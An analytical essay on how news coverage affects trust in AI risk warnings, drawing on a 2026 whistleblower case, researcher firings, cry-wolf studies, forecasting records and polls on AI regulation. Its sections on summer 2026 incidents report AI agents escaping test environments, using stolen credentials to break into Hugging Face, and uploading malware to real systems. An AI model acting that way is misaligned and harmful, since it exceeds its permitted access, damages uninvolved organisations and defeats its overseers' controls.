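Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The whistleblower gave up money to speak out. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by raising the company's valuation. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, which he also accused, so he could profit if frightening warnings attract investors and lose money if they scare investors off. He may also have gained a public platform, though he said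 he was leaving the industry altogether.

The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon is sincere, and much weaker evidence that he is right. Some of what he reported was his colleagues' beliefs, which he was in a good position to know. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and both men still had jobs to lose. But Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure to race would do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise stresses that he called the companies' safety work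 inadequate, not fake.

Many outlets carried the story, but anyone could read the posts. According to Hopkins, *The Wall Street Journal* ran it within hours, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, rewrote the Axios interview. Fortune (2026) published the Associated Press report. It also published Lichtenberg's analysis and a weary piece by one of its own reporters about yet another doomsday post that unsettled the public, so one outlet treated the story in three quite different ways.

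Coxon's main post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, since the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma. The view counts also don't show that anyone changed their mind. Testing that would take a survey comparing similar people who had and had not seen the posts.

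### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes conflicting accounts from OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. The researchers denied misconduct in an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied on X the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust".

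Headlines reflected the account of whoever had spoken last or most forcefully. On October 2 the main headline was the company's allegation, as in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, CBS News ran *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and ABC News ran an Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, put in the headline that the researchers had been involved in investigating the hack of Hugging Face. Readers who stopped following the story after the first day knew only that OpenAI had accused the researchers of a leak.

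The researchers had lost their jobs and had reputations to defend, and OpenAI would have been foolish to say that it dismissed people for raising safety concerns. Each side would probably have issued its denial whether or not it was true, so the denials are weak evidence. The points on which they agree are more useful. According to ABC News, Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the hack. The letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute is over whether sharing them broke the rules. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, but did not say which information or how.

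### Companies reporting on themselves

AI companies made the year's statements most damaging to their own interests. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic announced that its models had also reached real computer systems, PBS reported. The two announcements came about a week apart, and both companies paused some evaluations.

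These reports embarrassed the companies and gave critics specific failures to cite. A company might still welcome the implication that its agents are good hackers, and disclosing an incident first lets it give the first account. OpenAI may also have had little choice, since Hugging Face was a victim with its own reasons to talk, and staying silent would have been risky. That makes the disclosure somewhat less of a sacrifice but also more believable, because a false account would have been easy to expose. METR published its own detailed report on the incident in late August, which helps readers judge whether the break-in happened as described more than any number of outlets repeating OpenAI's announcement would.

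### A capability claim on the company's site and in the news

Self-reported capability claims usually involve no victim or outside investigator. One example is Anthropic's claim, reported by Axios, of an improvement in its unreleased "Model 2". When Anthropic publishes the claim on its own pages, its interest is obvious. Axios had no access to the tests, so its report confirms only that Anthropic made the claim, which readers could already check.

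Suppose a company would announce an improvement with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.5 if it were not. The announcement should raise a reader's belief in the improvement from 0.20 to 0.31, whether they read it on the company's site or in an article that only repeats it. A reader who mistakes the claim for the outlet's own finding, and applies the likelihood ratio of 6 used earlier for a careful outlet, will reach 0.60, which is far too high. If the outlet asks outside experts to test such claims, and publishes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, its article justifies a belief of 0.57.

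Readers may not notice which kind of article they are reading. When researchers put the BBC's name on messages, belief in the false ones rose about as much as belief in the true ones, and a trusted newspaper could have a similar effect on a company's claim. No experiment appears to have tested this with AI capability claims. Readers of the article also can't see the interest that the company's logo made plain, unless the reporter points it out.

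The company's site usually gives the method and qualifications that a short article leaves out. An outlet can make up for this by adding what the company would prefer to omit, such as a rival's better score or an independent expert's doubts. If the company later withdraws a result, outlets that repeated it may not retract their reports.

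## Repeated warnings, false alarms and corrections

An outlet that carries a warning may lose some credibility if the danger does not arrive. No published study appears to have tracked whether this happens with AI warnings. The nearest evidence comes from weather warnings, which forecasters issue in large numbers and later compare with the actual weather.

### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

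The US National Weather Service sorts its tornado forecasts into four outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by a tornado, a false alarm is a warning with no tornado, a missed event is a tornado with no warning, and an all-clear is neither a warning nor a tornado. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, a share called the false alarm ratio. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to stop responding to warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

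Much of the older research found no clear evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) cite such studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. But when they telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 severe weather events and asked what they had done, people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about 18% lower.

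Those people did not seem to know how often the warnings failed. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. Their ratings had no reliable link with what they did, so it is unclear how the real rate could have influenced them. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way, and only 11% of the households in the sample took part.

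*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, did not find the effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, and the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. But the average ratio was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of participants every recent tornado warning in their county had been false, so the survey mostly compared counties with high false alarm ratios to counties with even higher ones.

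Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after accounting for tornado strength and how much notice people had. In a regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed events lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. An outlet that ignores a real danger can therefore lose trust too.

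An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Participants decided whether to salt roads against overnight ice, some with a computer's advice. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), one version of the advice recommended salt 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%), so it caught two more icy nights but gave nine more false alarms. Participants trusted the cautious version less and followed it less often, though the effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues note that cutting the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

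The cry-wolf effect is probably real but fairly small, and a trusted outlet can probably stay credible after several failed warnings. Trust also affects what people count as a failure. In the telephone survey, people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer. When asked what a false alarm is, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning with no good basis, sometimes accusing the forecasters of lying. Readers may divide in the same way over an AI warning that doesn't come true, with those who already distrust the outlet thinking the warning had no good basis.

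### Warnings with a probability attached

A standard tornado warning does not give the probability of a tornado. When a warning does give a probability, a single case where nothing happens can't show that the probability was wrong. A source is well calibrated if the things it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nothing will happen after about nine in ten of its 10% warnings, and about a third of the time nothing will happen after ten in a row. The warnings can still be worth acting on. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million disaster, it pays for itself on average whenever the risk is above 1%.

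News headlines about AI risk often leave out the probability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. An editor could fairly shorten that to "AI could wipe out humanity, scientist warns", but "could" covers anything from 1% to 99%, and a reader may well take it to mean "probably will".

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a source's warnings come true as often as the source says, and a 30% chance that they never come true. The source warns of a series of unrelated dangers, giving each a 10% chance, and none of them happens. How much the reader still trusts the source depends on the probability that reached them.

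| Probability the reader thinks the source gave | Trust after one quiet outcome | Trust after five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.19 | Almost 0 |

The speaker was equally accurate in every row. A headline that omits the number makes the speaker look like a crank, and some of the blame probably falls on the outlet.

People seem to judge sources partly by how sure they sounded. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes earlier research in which confident speakers lost more trust than hesitant ones after making a false statement. LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding a probability estimate to the forecast raised trust and compliance. Kat Woods makes the same argument in her story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, where the villagers mistakenly treat one quiet night as proof that the boy was wrong.

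Fear of blame for a false alarm may keep people from warning at all. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found people reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. In one study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than of a likely, milder one. Their fear was reasonable, since participants in another study, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified when the harm did not occur. Speakers who had stated the probability kept more trust.

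Attaching a probability to a warning should not excuse every false alarm. If someone gives every danger a 10% chance, no single outcome can prove them wrong, and checking their calibration takes many warnings with clear results. Forecasters have thousands of tornado warnings to check, but nobody will have a comparable set for human extinction, and if it happened, nobody would be left to correct the record. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence either way, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years leaves about a 99% chance of surviving any one of them.

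A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. If Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their strongest models because their employees are afraid, nothing will go wrong with those models in public, and the Axios story may look like a false alarm to people who never learn that the models were withheld.

### When warnings agree or conflict

Readers often see several warnings at once. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, in which disaster warnings came from the government, an AI system or both. Participants trusted the government's warnings more than the AI system's. When the two agreed, trust and people's intention to protect themselves rose further. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

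The warnings were about natural disasters, and AI was a source of warnings rather than the danger. The result for agreement probably applies to news about AI too, even when the outlets that agree have only copied one another. The result for conflict is less likely to apply. Taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm compared with being caught in a flood, so following the more alarming source makes sense. Someone who reads in one outlet that AI is out of control and in another that the fear is hype has no similar precaution to take, and can believe the outlet they already prefer.

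### What corrections cost

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues report an experiment in which participants saw a false news story on a simulated Twitter feed. Some then saw the outlet retract it, some saw a third party question it, some saw both and some saw neither. The outlet's retraction corrected people's beliefs more than the third party's doubts did, but it also lowered their trust in the outlet. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a summary by the research partners, gives the sample as 2,862 people.

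Fact-checks have a similar drawback. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments by Bachmann and Valenzuela with 1,472 people in Chile. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in every format tested, but people who read them trusted the news less and thought the media more biased, especially when the fact-check had debunked something that suited their own views. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* covers a study by Stein in which journalists lost trust when they corrected claims. Participants had found all the claims plausible, so debunking an obviously absurd AI story might not reduce trust in a journalist.

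Some loss of trust is fair, because a retraction shows that the outlet made a mistake. But of two outlets with the same error rate, the one that corrects itself will look worse, because an outlet that leaves up a false AI story loses no trust unless somebody else notices. Research on disaster warnings is a little more encouraging. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and build trust in both the message and its source. Explaining why a warning failed, as well as announcing that it did, may help.

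### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one and that the other two relied on the same construction.

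That is one mistake affecting 0.4% of the manuscripts. OpenAI had also warned in its release notes that results without computer-checked proofs might be wrong (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). An outlet that reported 722 flawless proofs would have had to correct itself within a day, when the withdrawals came, but one that included the warning would not. Retraction Watch put both numbers in its headline, so even people who read no further could see how small the problem was.

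Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* describes an earlier, worse episode, in which Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post. The October release does not make his claim true, but it does show that anyone who concluded from the episode that OpenAI's mathematical claims were worthless was overgeneralizing.

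The low rate of withdrawals is also a minimum, since it covers only problems caught in the first day. It isn't evidence about whether OpenAI's models are safe. In August, critics in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had accused the company of breaking academic norms, a different complaint from getting the mathematics wrong.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

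Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had underestimated AI progress, although many readers treat bold claims about AI as hype. The public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders, who have something to sell, were a little too optimistic. Todd writes that what they predicted for the next six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

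The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

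Other scorecards look less favorable to people who predicted fast progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by mid-August and marked only one correct, the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those marked wrong included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable targets had been about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

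These results are consistent if the typical forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress and the most quotable forecasts overestimated it. News outlets tend to carry the quotable ones, so a reader who remembers a few failed predictions could decide that AI is overhyped even while it was exceeding most expectations.

Todd scored claims about AI capabilities. The results give people a reason to doubt anyone who dismissed earlier reports of AI progress, but they do not show that warnings of harm were right. Forecasters had mostly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were correct.

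### Models that entered real systems

The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest thing to a test of earlier risk claims. About a month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In forecasters' terms this was a missed event, not the false alarm that sceptics had expected, and those who had dismissed such an escape as science fiction were wrong.

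Anthropic's cases differed from OpenAI's, though some headlines made them sound the same. Muncaster's headline, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (2026), used the word "escaped". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) kept to the company's own wording. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) explained that OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to break out of isolation, whereas Anthropic had failed to seal the test. Even so, one Claude model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems.

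These events confirm the general warning that AI agents can attack real organisations without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence for the claim that developers cannot control their models at all. Anthropic's models were running without the cyber safeguards in its released products, as is usual in such tests. When the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four incidents and no others as serious, although Claude did part of the searching.

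Anthropic announced three incidents in July, after a search that missed some of the transcripts, and corrected the count to four in September. The July headlines were accurate when published, but a reader who saw only those still has the wrong number.

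## From belief in the risk to support for policy

Most Americans already want the government to regulate AI, so an outlet that makes a warning more believable has few people left to persuade. It may have more influence on how strict people want the rules to be and whether the issue affects their vote.

### How many people already agree

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. More Democrats than Republicans said "too fast" (76% against 54%), but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

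Other polls from 2026 had similar results. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and seven in ten people expected it to cut jobs. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

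Support depends a lot on the question asked. The table shows some results from *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates safety rules.

| What voters considered | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should address the "serious risk" of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% |
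| Mandatory guardrails, when the alternative is no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Formal safety review before release, with arguments for and against | 65% | 19% |
| Government safety testing, with arguments for and against | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international safety standards, with arguments for and against | 55% | 26% |

The first two items asked people to agree or disagree with a statement and gave no counterargument. The second also told them that the risk was serious. When people read arguments on both sides, support was still well ahead, but there was much more disagreement. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how much support a policy would have once companies and politicians started arguing about it.

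When a policy already has high support, an outlet can add less to it. A familiar outlet's name seems to shift belief in a single headline by at least 0.15 standard deviations. If it also raised support for a policy by 0.15 standard deviations, which is a generous assumption, support would rise from 50% to 56%, but only from 80% to 84%, or from 95% to 96%.

Voters are more open to persuasion about how strict the rules should be, because many evidently want something done but have no firm view about what. When AIPI offered a choice between guardrails and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 66% chose guardrails and 21% chose the ban. Yet 63% preferred the same ban to no regulation at all.

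There is also room to make people care more about AI. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe the survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and conclude that most people support rules on AI without treating them as a priority. AI has become more prominent since then, and data centres featured in several races in the 2026 midterm elections.

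### Fear of AI and support for rules

People who think AI is more dangerous tend to want more restrictions on it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. The paper measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA or future generations. It compared this score with support for slowing AI development and for banning its most advanced forms, such as AI smarter than humans.

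Among people with similar backgrounds and similar levels of trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI down and 0.59 more supportive of bans. These are strong links for survey research. But people could support a ban without expecting a catastrophe. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the average answer was 3.86 on whether extinction was likely and 4.66 on whether to ban AI smarter than humans.

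Trust had weaker links with policy views, and the direction depended on whom people trusted. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less supportive of slowing AI down. People who reported more trust in government on a single question were also less supportive (a correlation of −0.28), mostly because they tended to trust AI companies as well. When the researchers compared people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive. A story that makes readers distrust both the companies and the officials who would regulate them could therefore raise support through distrust of the companies and lower it through distrust of the officials.

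A German survey from the same summer found almost no link between the fear that AI will become uncontrollable and support for regulating it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used answers from 1,506 people to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of how each answer depends on the others. About 90% of the sample wanted legal requirements for AI. The fear explained only 0.4% of the variation in that answer, compared with 13.4% for voting intention and 32.9% for opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules.

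The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the Americans answered questions about slowdowns and bans while the Germans answered a question about having any legal requirements at all. Of the Germans who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But 92% of Germans who thought the rules were about right wanted legal requirements, as did 93% of those who thought them too weak. The network's figures work out to about 91% support for legal requirements among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful.

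An experiment on outlets could have the same problem. If researchers asked only whether the government should regulate AI, they might conclude that the outlet made no difference, even if it had changed how strict people wanted the rules to be.

The German survey also asked whether people had recently seen or heard anything about AI in the media. Among those who had, 92% wanted legal requirements, against 82% of those who had not. This gap is larger than the one between the most and least fearful, which might mean that coverage affects support more by reaching people than by worrying them. But people who notice news about AI differ from others in many ways, and the survey data did not include which outlets they used.

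### Cause and correlation

Neither survey shows that fear leads people to support regulation. Someone who already wants to restrain large technology companies may call AI dangerous to strengthen the case for doing so. Someone who dislikes rapid change may both fear AI and want to slow it down for that reason. In either case, a trusted outlet could convince a reader that AI is more dangerous than they thought without changing their views on policy.

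Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation. Cremaschi and colleagues' study doesn't establish it either, although the arrows in their network look causal. The researchers decided some of the possible directions in advance, and their three-day survey couldn't show whether a change in one opinion came before a change in another.

Experiments avoid much of this problem by changing the belief directly. When Brodeur and colleagues gave people a negative text about AI's energy use, belief that AI was good for the environment fell by roughly 0.5 standard deviations, judging by the published standard errors, and support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by roughly 0.1. Support therefore changed by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in belief, less than half the 0.49 that Bullock and colleagues found. The comparison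 is loose, because electricity use and harm to people are different worries. Still, part of the link in the American survey probably comes from other traits of the people who worry about AI.

Some people may respond to a warning by changing their own behaviour. Readers of the negative text lowered their expected use of chatbots over the next six months by 9.3 points on a 200-point scale. This was larger than the change in their support for regulation.

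Other readers may accept that the danger is real but doubt that the government can do anything about it. Researchers tested frightening and hopeful messages about catastrophic AI risk on 1,200 Americans. The frightening messages raised people's sense of danger most, but the hopeful ones raised support for regulation most, partly by persuading people that it would work. An outlet that specialises in alarming stories could be very good at spreading fear but less good at building support for a law.

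### Tests of what makes people act

Some groups that want stronger rules have tested which warnings work best. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that the public needs to pressure politicians over AI. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

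Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity) did worst. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows which ones they prefer but not whether any of them had an effect. A message could come last and still persuade many people. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or called a representative. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The low score for existential risk may likewise partly reflect how the researchers worded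 its three messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest, but they have a weakness. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may be more useful to campaigners, since they scored almost as well and more consistently, and both parties see children's safety as a legitimate concern.

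Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that has no precedent. The last explanation fits what Engagious found the following summer, when the break-in by OpenAI's agents gave people a real event to think about. Engagious' second script began with familiar problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the break-in, and only then turned to catastrophe. The two tests may therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the warning about extinction that did badly in 2025 was presented on its own, while the similar warning that did better in 2026 followed an account of a real event.

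Engagious also found that people's trust in government affected which policies they would accept. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures more than the general idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

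These were small group discussions designed to find a persuasive script, so they can't show how common any of these views are. Neither Engagious nor Trippenbach and colleagues varied the outlet. Their results suggest that the choice of subject matters a good deal, and that choice is up to the outlet. For example, the headline of Ortutay and Sanders' Associated Press story on a poll mentioned only the speed of AI development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), on the same poll, added in its headline that eight in ten people want AI kept under human control.

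### Estimating the outlet's effect on policy

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how much changing the messenger would affect support for regulation. The negative text lowered belief by 29.4 points and raised support by 5.4, or about 0.19 points of support gained for each point of belief lost. Crediting the text to a news article lowered belief by 2.1 points more than crediting it to a scientist. If the messenger affected support only through belief, the news version should have raised support by about 0.4 points more than the scientist version, on a 200-point scale.

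The measured difference went the other way: the scientist's version raised support by 7.6 points and the news version by 3.3. But the 4.3-point gap has a confidence interval of roughly −2 to 11, so it is compatible with a tiny effect in either direction. Even the 5.4-point rise that the estimate relies on has an interval from about zero to 11. An experiment would need more than 200,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference.

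The estimate is low partly because both messengers were respectable. The table below instead takes effects on belief from earlier experiments and applies them to a policy that 65% of people already support, like the formal safety review in the AIPI poll. The middle column assumes that each standard deviation of change in belief moves support by 0.2, as in the experiment on AI and energy, and the right column assumes 0.5, as in the American survey.

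| What changes about the messenger | Effect on belief, in standard deviations | Rise in support, weak link (0.2) | Rise in support, strong link (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news article replaces a scientist | 0.04 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| A headline carries the name of a familiar outlet | 0.15 | 1 point | 3 points |
| An invented outlet has a high credibility rating, not a low one | 1.55 | 11 points | 23 points |

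The bottom row is an upper limit, and the middle row is the most plausible for ordinary news. A rise of one to three points would be hard to detect in a typical poll; the September poll of 2,140 adults had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Such a rise might decide a close referendum, but it would make little difference to a policy with 65% support.

All these figures are for one exposure to one claim, and an audience that hears warnings from the same outlet for months might change its views more. The figures are also averages, so opposite effects on Democrats and Republicans could cancel out.

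### Votes and officials

The estimates assume that an outlet can affect support for a policy only by changing how dangerous people think AI is. That may be wrong, because in one of Robison's experiments, news of lobbying weakened support for a proposal but not people's belief that the proposal would work. A viewer might likewise believe a distrusted channel's warning about AI and still oppose the law its hosts promote.

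An outlet can also change how much people care about a policy they already support, which communication researchers call agenda-setting. A trusted newspaper that leads with AI every day tells its readers that the subject is important, even if no single story changes their minds. This could matter more than persuasion. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 65% support safety reviews and 2% of those supporters would change their vote over the issue. If an outlet raised support to 66%, it would add 3,000 supporters but only about 60 people who would vote on the issue. If it left support at 65% and raised the 2% to 3%, it would add about 1,950 people who would vote on the issue.

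The evidence that outlets do this for AI is thin. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after experts issued a widely reported statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The subject of the story seems to have mattered more than the prominence of the people giving the warning. But searches are a poor measure of what people want from politicians, and the researchers did not compare outlets.

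In the AIPI poll, 74% of respondents thought AI would become a more important political issue. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An outlet that persuaded its audience that one party had a better plan could therefore win votes for that party without changing anyone's view of the danger.

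When the public doesn't treat an issue as a priority, politicians and organised interests have more freedom to decide it. Trippenbach and colleagues think this favours the technology companies, because they have the stronger lobby. On such issues, outlets that officials read also have more influence. Most Americans had never heard of Axios in 2025, yet within hours of its story about employees' fears, a congressman and a senator were calling for oversight. If one such report persuaded a committee chair to hold a hearing, it could do more for a policy than a small rise in public support, but public surveys would not detect that effect.

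Officials depend on outlets for much the same reason as other readers, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act could reduce that dependence. The bill, from a Republican and a Democratic senator, would protect AI company employees who report safety risks to the government and would override some non-disclosure agreements. If it became law, officials could hear from more of these employees directly and would have less need to judge their claims by the outlet that published them. In the AIPI poll, 69% of voters supported the bill, including 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats.
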